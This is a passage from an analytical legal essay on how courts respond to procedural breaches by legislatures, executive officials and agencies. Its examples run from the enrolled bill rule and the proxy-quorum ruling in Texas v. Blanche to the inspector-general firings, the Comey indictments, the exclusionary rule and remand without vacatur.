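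Justice Scalia thought the Court should not have looked into the question. The enrolled bill indicated that it had started in the House, and he would have accepted that as he would accept a statement that a quorum was present. The majority answered in a footnote that where a constitutional provision is implicated, "Field does not apply".

Taken literally, the footnote leaves very little of the enrolled bill rule, because the requirement that both houses pass the same text is also a constitutional provision. The judges in the Public Citizen case did not believe that the Supreme Court had meant to overrule a century-old doctrine in what they called "an obscure footnote". Graves offers a narrower reading that keeps both decisions, in which courts may not reopen factual disputes about what happened in Congress but may decide what the Constitution requires when everyone agrees on the facts.

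A later Supreme Court case, *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), fits this reading fairly well. The Court declined to investigate who is on the Senate floor during a session. It would accept the Senate's record of a quorum "under a valid Senate rule", so judges can still decide whether the rule is valid.

### A quorum of absent members

The US Constitution requires a majority of each house as a quorum to do business, but names no consequence for acting without one. On 23 December 2022 the House passed the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2023, a $1.7 trillion spending law, by 225 votes to 201. 205 members voted in person. Another 226 had authorised colleagues to vote for them and record them as present, under a rule the House adopted in May 2020 because of COVID-19. Representative Chip Roy of Texas observed that most members were not in the chamber and asked whether he had any recourse. The presiding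 member told him that proxies counted.

Texas sued in 2023 over two parts of the law. One was the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which requires employers to accommodate needs related to pregnancy and childbirth. The other was a $20 million immigration pilot programme. In February 2024 a federal district court held that Texas had standing, meaning enough of a stake to sue, only on the pregnancy law. The court ruled that proxies could not count towards a quorum, and it barred the federal government from enforcing the pregnancy law against Texas.

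A panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed this decision by two votes to one in August 2025. AP (2025) reported that the Justice Department had continued to defend the law under President Trump. The full court set the panel's decision aside in January 2026 and heard the case again. On 20 November 2026 it ruled for Texas by nine votes to eight.

Writing for the majority in *State of Texas v. Blanche*, Wilson (2026) held that House members must be present to count toward a quorum, and that the House cannot use its power over its own rules to avoid this. The Constitution lets a smaller number of members compel absent ones to attend, which would make little sense if absent members could be present by proxy. According to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Holds PWFA Was Unconstitutionally Enacted*, the majority left open whether members could take part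 by video or vote by proxy once a real quorum had assembled.

Judge Graves, who had written the overturned panel opinion, dissented for seven judges. He argued that the Constitution lets each house decide how to establish that a majority is present. Since 1789, Congress has passed measures by unanimous consent with few members on the floor, presuming a quorum unless someone questions it. That practice is hard to defend if physical presence is essential. The majority can reply that an unchallenged presumption differs from an official record showing that most members were elsewhere. But that distinction gives legislators a reason to keep vaguer records.

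The judges were much less divided about proof. Graves and the six judges who joined him agreed with the majority that the enrolled bill rule did not bar the case, because the House's own record showed how it had reached a quorum. A challenger who had to prove the same defect from witnesses or security footage would probably still lose.

The decision may not last. The government has about ninety days from the judgment to ask for Supreme Court review, and IBTimes UK's *Court Kills Pregnant Worker Protections in Three States* quotes the law professor Jonathan Adler as doubting that the decision will stand. The parties disputed standing, the enrolled bill rule and the meaning of a quorum, but the government did not rely on the argument that a law passed without a quorum might still be valid.

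### Cooley's argument

The best-known objection to that further argument comes from Thomas Cooley, the Michigan judge whose 1868 treatise the Illinois court used in the dispute over Woodland's money. Cooley accepted that many procedural rules in ordinary statutes are directory, but he thought it dangerous to treat procedural rules in constitutions the same way.

He reasoned that a statute may contain many minor instructions to officials, but a constitution is a solemn and lasting document by which the people limit those who govern them, and they would not include a rule of procedure in it unless they thought the rule important. If a constitution fixes a time or manner for using a power, a court should therefore presume that the legislature can use the power only at that time and in that manner. A court that calls the rule directory lets the legislature choose whether to follow the constitution's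 limits on its power.

Cooley was arguing against a position that courts had taken. In the 1850s, the Ohio Supreme Court had treated the state constitution's ban on bills with more than one subject as directory, leaving compliance to the legislators' sense of duty. The court did not fully abandon that position until 2004.

His premise is weaker for some modern constitutions than for the ones he had in mind, since many American state constitutions are now very long and contain matters that nobody would call fundamental. He also says little about people who have relied on a defective law, the concern that saved the jury verdict in *Normandin*. But his argument explains why the legislative purpose test tends to give a different result here. A judge can plausibly suppose that a legislature writing rules for an agency would excuse a minor lapse, but it is harder to suppose that a constitution's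 framers meant to let the legislature excuse its own lapses.

### Special lawmaking procedures

Courts most readily hold a law invalid for a procedural breach when a constitution requires a special procedure for that kind of law. In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales provided that any bill to abolish its upper house needed voters' approval in a referendum before it could be presented for royal assent. Any bill to repeal that provision needed the same approval. A Labor government then took office, and both houses passed bills to repeal the provision and abolish the upper house without holding a referendum. Members of the upper house sued to stop ministers from presenting the bills for assent.

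The government reasonably argued that an ordinary majority had created the referendum requirement, so an ordinary majority could remove it. The High Court of Australia rejected this argument by three to two in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* in 1931, and the Privy Council upheld the decision the next year. An imperial statute of 1865 let colonial legislatures change their own constitutions, provided that they used whatever "manner and form" the existing law required. The legislature therefore had no power to remove the referendum requirement without a referendum. A court can use the same reasoning to hold an approval on day 21 void without inventing a penalty.

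*Harris v Minister of the Interior* (1952) concerned South Africa's first constitution, which protected the voting rights of people classified as "coloured" in the Cape. Parliament could take those rights away only if both houses sat together and two-thirds of all members agreed. In 1951 Parliament passed an Act moving these voters to a separate roll, using ordinary majorities in each house. The government argued that Parliament had become sovereign in 1931 and could now pass laws by any procedure it chose. The country's highest court unanimously held the Act void. It reasoned that even a sovereign parliament must act through the body the constitution designates, which for this subject was a joint sitting.

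*Harris* depended less on the law's silence about remedies than its reputation suggests, because one clause stated that a repeal of the protected sections would not be valid without the special vote. The aftermath is discouraging, since the government kept trying until it succeeded. It created a "High Court of Parliament" to overrule the judges, but they struck that down too. It then added enough of its own supporters to the Senate to obtain the two-thirds majority, and removed the voters in 1956. The judges upheld that law because Parliament had followed the procedure.

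It is also easier to prove whether a special procedure was followed if the constitution requires a record of it. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, the Speaker had to certify on certain bills that two-thirds of members had voted for them. The Privy Council held in *Bribery Commissioner v Ranasinghe* that an uncertified bill could not change the constitution. The government pointed to later official reprints of the Act, but Swinton quotes Lord Pearce's answer that if Parliament could not make the bill valid by purporting to enact it, "it certainly could not do so by reprinting it".

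### A pause cut short

The constitutional case closest to the 30-day statute comes from Australia. Section 57 of its constitution gives a government a way to pass a law that the Senate opposes. If the Senate blocks a bill, the House of Representatives can pass it again after three months. If the Senate blocks it a second time, the Governor-General may dissolve both houses, and after an election the two can eventually vote on the bill together.

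The House passed a bill to create a Petroleum and Minerals Authority in December 1973. The Senate received it the next day, just before the summer break, and put off the debate. The Senate rejected the bill in April 1974, and the House passed it again within days. An election followed, and a joint sitting passed the bill that August.

Several states challenged the law, and in *Victoria v Commonwealth* (1975) a majority of the High Court of Australia held it invalid. The federal government had counted the three months from the first vote in the House, but the majority counted from the Senate's rejection or failure to pass the bill. They did not accept that the Senate had "failed to pass" a bill merely by declining to deal with it in a day, so by their count only a few days had gone by.

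The majority treated the three-month wait as a condition of the power to bypass the Senate. The wait gave the two houses time to reconsider and perhaps agree, and nobody could tell from a later vote what they would have done with that time. The result looks severe because an election and a joint sitting had since endorsed the bill, but if a later majority could cure the defect, a government confident of winning an election would have no reason to wait.

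### Participation and hurried committees

A duty to involve the public is harder to enforce in this way, because nobody can say exactly when a legislature has done enough. South Africa's present constitution requires the upper house of Parliament to "facilitate public involvement" in its work. In *Doctors for Life International v Speaker of the National Assembly* (2006), an anti-abortion group complained that the house had done too little on four health bills. Provincial legislatures were supposed to hold hearings, but most held none on two of the bills, which dealt with abortion services and traditional healers.

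The Constitutional Court asked whether Parliament had acted reasonably, given how important each bill was and how much public interest it had attracted. It found a breach for those two bills but not for a bill on dental technicians, which few people had wanted to discuss. The majority held the two laws invalid because it considered public involvement part of making a law, and because a general clause of the constitution requires courts to declare laws and conduct inconsistent with it invalid. Justice Yacoob dissented. He accepted that Parliament had a duty to involve the public but did not think that a law's validity depended on Parliament fulfilling it.

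Israel's Supreme Court went further, with less text to rely on. By 2006 it had claimed the power to void a law for serious defects in its passage, but had never used it (Navot, 2006, *Judicial Review of the Legislative Process*). In a 2004 case about poultry farming, the judges listed participation among the basic principles of lawmaking but let the law stand. In another case that year, they let a law stand even though some members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, had voted twice, because the extra votes had not changed the result.

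The court finally used the power in *Quantinsky v Knesset* (2017). In December 2016, the government's large budget bill included a tax on people who owned three or more homes. The finance committee received a heavily revised text late in the evening and approved it overnight. The majority voided the tax, holding that committee members had not had a real opportunity to understand the proposal and form a view, and that this defect went to the heart of the legislative process.

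Other courts that review legislative procedure have looked for a similar threshold. Navot reports that Spain's constitutional court would void a law for a breach of parliamentary rules only if the breach substantially distorted how the house formed its will. In 1994, France's Constitutional Council found that a house had acted irregularly by rejecting 46 amendments in one block, but that the irregularity was not substantial given what the amendments were about. Under these tests, courts must judge how serious a breach is, which Cooley wanted to exclude. That judgement seems unavoidable for a duty such as participation, since every busy legislature hurries some of its work, but a court can check a quorum or a three-month interval by counting.

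### Limiting the damage

Voiding a law can harm far more people than voiding a single decision. The most extreme example is from Manitoba, Canada. The Manitoba Act of 1870 required the province to print and publish its statutes in English and French, but in 1890 the province switched to English alone and continued that way for most of the next century. In *Reference re Manitoba Language Rights* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to call the duty directory and held that every English-only statute was invalid.

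That ruling alone would have left Manitoba with almost no law. Courts, town councils and contracts depended on the void statutes, and so did the legislature that would have to replace them. The court therefore treated the old laws as valid for the minimum time needed to translate, re-enact and publish them, and later set deadlines in 1988 and 1990. Lawyers call this suspended invalidity, meaning that a court declares a law invalid but lets it keep its effect until a set date. The judges justified it by the rule of law, which requires both that a government obey the constitution and that a body of law exist. They did not extend the suspension to English-only statutes passed after the ruling.

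South Africa's Constitutional Court used the same method in *Doctors for Life* and gave Parliament 18 months to repeat the process properly. Parliament held new proceedings and passed new versions of both laws. The people who had wanted to speak were heard, but the group that brought the case did not get rid of the legislation it opposed.

The Israeli court chose a narrower remedy in *Quantinsky*. It returned the tax to the finance committee, where the fault had occurred, and left the earlier steps valid, so the Knesset could correct the mistake without starting again. This works only if the fault lies at an identifiable point and the bill's supporters are still in office.

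The Fifth Circuit limited the damage in a third way, by narrowing who benefits from its ruling. It reasoned that the House had not validly passed the spending law, but its order protects only Texas, as an employer, from one part of that law, the pregnancy provisions. Private companies, including those in Texas, must still obey them. Judge Graves asked how a defect in the whole Act could lead to a remedy against a single part, and how Texas could challenge that part after accepting most of the money the Act gave it.

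The order was narrow because courts usually give a winning party only what it has asked for and shown a right to. But it leaves the status of the rest of the Act unsettled. In Reason's *En Banc Fifth Circuit Declares House COVID Proxy Voting Rule Unconstitutional* (2026), Adler argues that the ruling exposes the broader legislation to attack. The package also contained the Electoral Count Reform Act, which governs how Congress counts the votes for President. With a suspended declaration, the court would have been more honest about the size of the problem, because it would have told Congress what to re-enact and by when. The US Supreme Court has occasionally done something similar, as in 1982, when it delayed the effect of its ruling against the bankruptcy courts for several months so that Congress could fix them.

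### Should legislatures police themselves?

Many judges think courts should not review how a law was passed. A judge in an English railway case of 1871 wrote that "we do not sit here as a court of appeal from parliament", and that it was for Parliament to repeal an Act passed improperly. The US Constitution lets each house of Congress set its own rules of procedure, and judges who second-guess those rules risk being drawn into party conflict. Defenders of legislative autonomy add that voters, opposition parties and the President's veto already give Congress good reasons to follow its own procedures.

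Bar-Siman-Tov replies mainly to the last of these points. He examined the pressures that are supposed to make legislators follow the rules and concluded that many of them encourage violations instead. Voters focus on results and give little attention to procedure. Party leaders enforce the rules but often have the most to gain from breaking them. In one of his examples, House leaders held the vote on the 2003 Medicare bill open for nearly three hours while they looked for a majority.

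*The puzzling resistance to judicial review of the legislative process* (2011) argues that concern for judicial restraint makes reviewing a law's procedure easier to justify than reviewing its content. American courts routinely strike down laws because of their content, which may permanently prevent the legislature from adopting a policy. A legislature that loses on procedure can pass the same law again, as South Africa's did.

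This reply is persuasive when the challenge comes quickly, but less so for the pregnancy law, where the final appeal ruling came almost four years after the vote. The Congress that passed the law has ended, and its successors may not have the votes or the time to rebuild a $1.7 trillion compromise. Texas also attacked a law it opposed and left alone the spending it wanted. A late procedural challenge can therefore work as a veto over policy, which is what defenders of legislative autonomy fear.

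A time limit on challenges would answer much of that objection while still letting courts hear them. Iowa's courts, for example, hear complaints that a bill covered more than one subject only until the state adds the law to its official code. Legislators who break the rule still risk a successful challenge, and everyone else can rely on the statute after a known date.

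## Undoing what an official's unlawful step produced

When officials breach a procedure, someone can lose a job, or prosecutors can obtain an indictment or a confession. A court then has to decide whether to undo that result, usually under a legal text that doesn't address the question.

### Seventeen inspectors general

Inspectors general work inside US federal agencies and look for fraud, waste and other misconduct. The President may remove them, but the Inspector General Act requires him to notify Congress 30 days beforehand. Law&Crime reports that President Trump gave only a loss of confidence as his reason for such removals in his first term, and that Congress responded in 2022 by also requiring "detailed and case-specific reasons". The Act names no consequence for skipping either step.

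On 24 January 2025 Trump removed 17 inspectors general at once. According to AP's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*, each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Their agencies cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Eight sued for reinstatement and back pay.

On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the President had broken the Act and the arguments for reinstatement "compelling", according to FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*. She still refused to order reinstatement. A plaintiff who wants an injunction must show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money or another later remedy could not make good. If she reinstated the eight, the President could notify Congress and lawfully remove them a month later. They had therefore lost a month's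 work, which she concluded "is not irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025).

Reyes did not decide whether the Constitution lets Congress restrict these removals. She paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled on the firing of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2026 the Court upheld that firing and overturned a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the leaders of some agencies. The ruling weakens the inspectors general's position, although a duty to give notice restricts the President much less than a ban on firing without good cause. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* shows no appeal against Reyes's order up to 22 July 2026, when both sides were preparing to ask for judgment without a trial.

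Her reasoning is sound for the plaintiffs' own loss. But the notice was for Congress, presumably so that legislators could question a removal before it took effect. The President would also have had to write specific reasons for removing 17 people, and he might have dropped a few names. The senators who lost the chance to question the removals took part only by filing a supporting brief, so the court measured the harm to people the notice did not mainly protect.

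### Officials who kept their posts

The U.S. Supreme Court reached a different result in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which concerned a member of the Federal Reserve Board, the body that runs the US central bank. In August 2025 the President tried to fire Lisa Cook over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denied. The statute allows removal only "for cause" and specifies no procedure. By five votes to four, the Court held that Cook was probably entitled to notice and some chance to respond. It reasoned that when Congress created the Federal Reserve, the settled legal meaning of a fixed term that could end early only "for cause" included a hearing. The Court left in place an injunction that kept her in office while her lawsuit continued.

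The President could try again with Cook too. The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court rejects Trump's bid to fire Federal Reserve governor* reports that he called the ruling "strictly procedural" and promised immediate action. But Cook's answer to the charges might show that there was no cause to remove her, in which case the President would have no power to remove her. An inspector general has no such defence, because the President needs only to give his reasons. Cook was also still in office, and the Court relied on an old practice of protecting sitting officials until a court settled who held the post. The inspectors general, however, had been out of office for eight months, and the President had already nominated successors to some of them.

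Repeating the step is harder when it depends on someone else's consent. The government can remove the director of Voice of America, the broadcaster it funds, only if a majority of an advisory board approves. A federal judge permanently blocked it from removing the director, Michael Abramowitz, without that approval. On appeal, the government argued that he should have complained to an administrative board for federal employees. According to Law&Crime's *Judges seem skeptical of Kari Lake's pitch for ousting VOA head*, Judge Florence Pan replied that this could take years, during which the government would in effect have removed him without the advisory board's approval.

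A court can also reinstate someone who no longer needs the job. In October 2026 a judge in New York held that the Justice Department had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, without notice or a chance to respond. He reinstated her retroactively, with pay from July 2025 until she accepted other work that December, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. The order gave her money and a corrected record without disrupting an office, one of the things Reyes had worried about. The government said it would appeal.

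### A hearing before the wrong judge

Other cases concern work done by an official who should not have held the post. The US Constitution specifies who may appoint federal officers but not what happens to the work of someone appointed improperly.

An in-house judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, found that Raymond Lucia had misled prospective clients about a retirement strategy. The sanctions included a $300,000 penalty and a lifetime ban from the investment industry. Commission staff had chosen the judge, but the Supreme Court held in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) that the Constitution required the Commission itself to appoint him. Because Lucia had objected in time, he was entitled to a new hearing.

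The Court did not require him to show that a properly appointed judge would have reached a different result. It also barred the same judge from rehearing the case, even if he now had a valid appointment, because he could hardly be expected to approach it as if he had never decided it. Justice Breyer thought this went too far, because nobody had accused the judge of doing anything wrong. The majority added that its remedy gave people a reason to raise such objections. Without it, a litigant who expected the same ruling again would have little reason to pay for a second hearing.

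### The Comey and James indictments

In November 2025 Judge Cameron Currie dismissed criminal charges against former FBI director James Comey, who is Maurene Comey's father, and New York attorney general Letitia James, both opponents of President Trump. Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide and former personal lawyer to Trump, had obtained both indictments as interim chief federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia. She had never worked as a prosecutor before. Currie held her appointment unlawful because her predecessor had already served the four months that the law allowed for an interim appointment.

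Halligan alone had presented the cases to the grand juries, the panels of citizens who decide whether to charge someone, and she alone had signed the indictments. Attorney General Pam Bondi later issued orders approving Halligan's actions, but Currie considered this "too late in the day". She dismissed the cases without prejudice, which in principle lets prosecutors bring the charges again.

In its appeal, the government called the fault a "paperwork mistake", according to Law&Crime's *DOJ refuses to take 'strong medicine'*. Any authorised government lawyer may present a case to a grand jury, and Bondi could have authorised Halligan under a different statute. The government argued that the right question was whether the grand juries would have decided differently if Halligan had been lawfully appointed, and that they plainly would not have. Comey answered that the state cannot prosecute anyone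 through a person with no right to exercise its authority, according to the summary of his brief in Law&Crime's *Comey catches DOJ saying one thing to bury Jack Smith's report*.

Without Halligan, there might have been no indictment of Comey for a grand jury to consider, because career prosecutors had advised against charging him. The government's comparison leaves out this possibility because it keeps her in the grand jury room and changes only her title. After the dismissals, the Justice Department tried to indict James again and failed. That failure makes it harder to treat the defect as harmless, though it doesn't prove that the appointment made the difference, since a later grand jury may have heard other evidence or seen news coverage.

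Dismissal without prejudice normally lets the government correct its error and charge the defendant again, but it may be too late to do so in Comey's case. The five-year limit for charging him expired a few days after the indictment. A federal statute usually gives prosecutors six more months after a dismissal, but Currie suggested in a footnote that an invalid indictment doesn't stop the clock.

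The federal appeals court for Virginia heard arguments on 15 September 2026. Foretek (2026), in *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*, reports that two of the three judges seemed to agree that the improper appointment doomed the cases. One judge asked what would stop a President from making one interim appointment after another and never seeking the Senate's approval. The government's lawyer said the government had no incentive to do that but conceded that its reading of the law would allow it. The appeal still appeared to be pending in November 2026.

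James benefited from a similar ruling in August 2026. An appeals court held that John Sarcone, the chief federal prosecutor in northern New York, was serving unlawfully when he demanded documents about her lawsuits against Trump and the National Rifle Association. His investigations cannot go forward as a result, according to *Acting U.S. attorney was serving illegally when he subpoenaed Letitia James* (Hausmann, 2026).

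### When Congress writes "no force or effect"

In the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, Congress limited who may temporarily fill a vacant senior office and for how long, and specified the consequence of a breach. If someone performs the office's duties in breach of those limits, the action "shall have no force or effect", so a court need not ask about harm. The Act also bars anyone from ratifying the action afterwards, so an order like Bondi's could not validate it.

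This express sanction covers only duties that a statute or regulation assigns to that officer alone, and many officials can delegate most of their work. The Act also exempts several offices from the rule, including the Senate-confirmed inspectors general and the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, who brings cases against employers and unions. An ambulance company challenged an acting general counsel who had stayed on unlawfully. Because of the exemption, the appeals court treated his acts as voidable rather than automatically void, but it still set aside the Board's order against the company because the company had objected in time. The Supreme Court agreed in *NLRB v. SW General* (2017) that he had served unlawfully.

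### Evidence that a jury may not see

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures but doesn't specify what happens to evidence from an unlawful search. The Supreme Court supplied the exclusionary rule, which generally bars prosecutors from using such evidence to prove a defendant's guilt. The Court adopted the rule for federal trials in 1914 and extended it to state trials in 1961.

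The defendant usually asks the judge to suppress the evidence before trial. The evidence must come from the breach, either directly or through a lead the breach gave the police. Prosecutors may still use it if the police also obtained it from an independent lawful source, or would inevitably have found it. The Court also asks whether exclusion would deter enough police misconduct to outweigh the harm it does, which may include letting a guilty person go. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested a man on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn five months earlier without updating its database. The Court let prosecutors use the drugs and pistol they found, because the error was isolated carelessness and excluding the evidence would deter very little misconduct.

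*Hudson v. Michigan* (2006) concerned a smaller procedural fault. Police with a valid warrant must normally knock, announce themselves and give the occupants a reasonable time to answer. Detroit officers announced themselves at Booker Hudson's home, waited three to five seconds and walked in through the unlocked door. They found cocaine and a loaded gun. Michigan admitted the breach, but the Court held five to four that prosecutors could use the evidence.

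Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that the officers would have searched the house and found the same things if they had waited. The rule protects people from violence, broken doors and the indignity of meeting the police half-dressed, but it has never protected an interest in hiding things that a warrant allows the police to take. He also feared that officers would wait too long if entering a few seconds early could lose them a conviction, and he thought civil lawsuits and police discipline would deter breaches well enough.

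Justice Breyer replied in dissent that the police found the evidence because they were inside the house, and that they were inside because they had entered unlawfully. As in the Halligan dispute, the link between a breach and what it produced depends on how one describes the lawful alternative. Breyer's argument about deterrence is stronger. Neither the majority nor the state could cite a reported case in which someone had won more than nominal damages for this breach alone, so an officer would have little reason to fear a lawsuit.

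The same year, the Court refused to exclude evidence as a remedy for breach of a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, police must tell an arrested foreigner that he can have his country's consulate notified. Oregon police arrested Moises Sanchez-Llamas, a Mexican citizen, after a shootout in which an officer was wounded, and never told him this. They did warn him in English and Spanish that he could stay silent and have a lawyer, and he then made incriminating statements.

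In *Sanchez-Llamas v. Oregon* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a foreign prisoner's statements could stay in evidence even though police had not told him he could have his consulate notified. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which requires this notice, did not require exclusion, and the majority saw only a weak connection between the notice and a confession. A consulate can help a prisoner find a lawyer, but the treaty doesn't require police to stop questioning him until it responds. The majority also thought police gain little by withholding the notice, so there was less misconduct to deter. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the Court had already refused to exclude recordings that tax agents made in violation of their own agency's rules.

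### A trial that came too late

A court can exclude an unlawfully obtained confession and still hold a trial. If the breach is a delay in bringing the accused to trial, the court may have no remedy smaller than barring the trial. The Sixth Amendment guarantees the accused a speedy trial but specifies no remedy for delay.

Clarence Strunk was convicted of driving a stolen car across a state line and received five years in prison. An appeals court found that the government had denied him a speedy trial but considered dismissal too drastic. It ordered his sentence reduced by 259 days to make up for the delay before his first court appearance on the charge.

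The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that compromise in *Strunk v. United States* (1973) and held that dismissal was the only possible remedy. A court that denies someone an impartial jury can hold a new trial with an impartial one. But a new trial cannot undo a delay, and a shorter sentence does nothing about the months a person spends under accusation. In the deadline cases, the Court let officials act late because the public still needed them to act, whereas the right to a speedy trial limits what the state may do to the accused.

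Judges are reluctant to find a breach because this remedy is so severe. A year earlier, in *Barker v. Wingo*, the Court had called dismissal "unsatisfactorily severe" because it may free a guilty defendant without a trial. Willie Barker had waited more than five years for his trial, but the Court found no violation, mainly because he had not wanted a quick trial and the delay had done him little harm. If courts could have reduced the sentence instead of dismissing the case, judges might have admitted more often that a trial came too late.

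Congress chose a middle course in the Speedy Trial Act of 1974, which generally requires a federal trial to begin within 70 days of the indictment or the defendant's first appearance in court, whichever is later. If prosecutors miss the limit and the defendant objects before trial, the judge must dismiss the charges but may allow prosecutors to bring them again. To decide whether to allow this, the judge considers how serious the offence is, why the delay happened and how a new prosecution would affect the administration of justice.

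### Whether a second attempt could end differently

The possibility of repeating a step can help or hurt the person who complains. The remedy in *Lucia* was practical because the Commission could simply hold another hearing. Reinstating the inspectors general looked pointless because the President could remove them again. A second attempt is useful to the person complaining if it could end differently. A new judge may believe a witness whom the first one doubted, and Cook may be able to disprove the charge against her. Reyes saw no such prospect for officials whom the President was free to remove and plainly wanted gone.

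This is a sensible way to avoid empty orders, but courts should be cautious about predicting that a proper procedure would have changed nothing. That prediction usually comes from the official who skipped the step and has an interest in the outcome. For example, the government had treated the first indictments as safe whatever title the prosecutor held, but the attempts to indict James again failed.

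Even an accurate prediction does not solve the problem of deterrence. In March 2025 Reyes said she was uncomfortable letting the President break the law without consequence, but six months later she made no order against him. The inspectors general can still seek back pay. If it covers only the 30 days' notice they should have had, skipping the notice would cost the government about one month's salary for each of the eight who sued.

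## Agency decisions: setting aside, sending back or leaving alone

Whole industries depend on the rules, licences and permits that US agencies issue, so a court that cancels one over a skipped step can affect far more people than a court that reinstates an official. Congress has supplied a general remedy for these decisions. The U.S. Code's *Scope of review* section, which comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, directs courts to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action taken "without observance of procedure required by law". People can therefore rely on this remedy when they sue over a duty that names no consequence.

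A court usually sets a decision aside by vacatur, an order that cancels it. Some judges doubt that the Act authorizes vacatur. Justice Gorsuch argued in 2023 that "set aside" may mean only that a court disregards an unlawful rule when deciding the case before it. Justice Kavanaugh defended the usual reading in 2024, and the Supreme Court expressly left the question open in 2025.

If a federal agency approved a product on day 21 of the invented 30-day period, the consumer group would have a valid claim under the Act but could still win very little in court. The same section requires courts to take account of prejudicial error, meaning one that did harm, and judges also claim discretion to leave an unlawful decision in force.

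### Errors that changed nothing

The leading case on harmless error in agency decisions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), which concerned two veterans seeking disability benefits. The Department of Veterans Affairs must tell each claimant what further evidence the claim needs, which parts the department will obtain and which the claimant must supply.

Woodrow Sanders said that a bazooka had exploded near his face in 1944 and blinded his right eye. An examination at his discharge in 1945 had found near-perfect vision, and the department twice refused his claim. Its letter told him what evidence he needed but not who should obtain it. Patricia Simmons had lost hearing in her left ear while working near aircraft. The department already accepted that her injury came from military service, but its letter explained in general terms how to prove that and did not explain how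 to show that her hearing had become bad enough for compensation.

A lower court had presumed that every such error was harmful unless the department proved that the claimant already knew the missing information or could not legally have won. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption six to three. Justice Breyer noted that the department could hardly prove that no helpful evidence existed anywhere. He held that whoever challenges an agency's decision normally has to show that the error was harmful, as in an ordinary civil appeal. Because the Administrative Procedure Act uses the same words about prejudicial error, this reasoning applies to agencies generally.

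Sanders lost. He had pursued his claim for decades and never said what evidence a proper letter would have led him to find. Simmons's case went back to the veterans' court, partly because she had missed a hearing test that nobody had told her about and that might have shown further damage.

Justice Souter argued in dissent that the department should carry the burden, since Congress had made it responsible for helping veterans with their claims. The majority partly allowed for that concern, accepting that courts may learn from experience which errors usually do harm, and that an error might count as harmful in a veteran's case even if it would not elsewhere.

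The majority's rule works well enough when the person complaining knows what he would have done differently, but badly when an agency never asks the public for comments, because nobody can list what unknown people would have written. In *Sugar Cane Growers v. Veneman* (2002), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a complete failure to invite comments is not harmless if there is "any uncertainty at all" about its effect. The consumer group would benefit from that approach if the agency had published no assessment. If the agency had published one nine days late, the group would have to show harm, much as challengers in Australia must show that a breach was material.

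### Ordering the agency to act

When an agency has made no decision for a court to set aside, the Administrative Procedure Act gives courts a separate power to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Supreme Court had this kind of lawsuit in mind in *Brock*, the dispute over job-training money.

The U.S. Supreme Court set the limits of this power in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Congress required the Bureau of Land Management to manage certain roadless areas in Utah "so as not to impair" their suitability for preservation as wilderness. Environmental groups complained that the Bureau was letting off-road vehicles damage these areas.

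The Court unanimously held that judges can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. Justice Scalia gave the example of a statute that gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to issue regulations. A court could order the Commission to issue them promptly but could not dictate their content. The duty to protect the roadless areas was different because Congress had set the goal and left the Bureau to choose the means. Scalia cited a similarly broad duty in another statute, which requires the government to manage a park in New Orleans so as to preserve knowledge of the history of jazz. A judge who ordered an agency to fulfill such a duty would have to decide whether it had complied, and might end up supervising its daily work.

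The groups also relied on the Bureau's own land use plan, which stated that one area "will be monitored and closed if warranted". The Court read such plans as statements of priorities that depend on money and competing work, so it did not treat this statement as a binding commitment. It predicted that the Bureau would write much vaguer plans if courts enforced every "will". The Bureau still could not act against its plan, and the Court left open the possibility that clear language might bind an agency to take a promised step.

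Konrad, in *The Shrinking Scope of Judicial Review*, criticises the decision for reading the power to compel narrowly. The effect is awkward, because courts can enforce a duty to file a report by 1 June but not a duty to keep land or products safe, which may matter much more. Still, the Court's fear of running an agency by injunction was reasonable. Legislators who want an enforceable duty have to break the goal into steps that a judge can check.

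Courts differ on what to do when an agency misses a deadline. One appeals court held in *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* that a judge must order the action once an agency has missed a fixed statutory deadline. Federal judges in Washington, D.C., instead weigh factors such as the length of the delay, any timetable that Congress set, the danger to health and the agency's other work. Under that approach, an agency with too few staff may be allowed to put other work ahead of an overdue task.

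### Sending a decision back without cancelling it

Courts can also find a decision unlawful, send it back to the agency to fix, and leave it in force in the meantime. Lawyers call this remand without vacatur. The usual test comes from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), in which the appeals court in Washington weighed how serious the defect was against how much disruption cancelling the decision would cause.

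Congress had told the Commission to recover about 100 percent of its budget from the businesses and institutions it licensed. The Commission exempted non-profit colleges from its annual fees, partly because they could not pass the cost on to customers. Allied-Signal, which processed uranium, said it could not pass on the cost either, because of foreign competition. The Commission refused to exempt it, and the court found that the Commission had not adequately explained why it treated the two differently.

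The court judged the seriousness of the defect by "the extent of doubt whether the agency chose correctly". The doubt was modest, because the Commission might well find a good reason for its choice. Cancelling the rule would have caused major disruption, because the Commission would have had to refund the fees and might never have been able to collect them again. The court therefore sent the rule back and left it in force.

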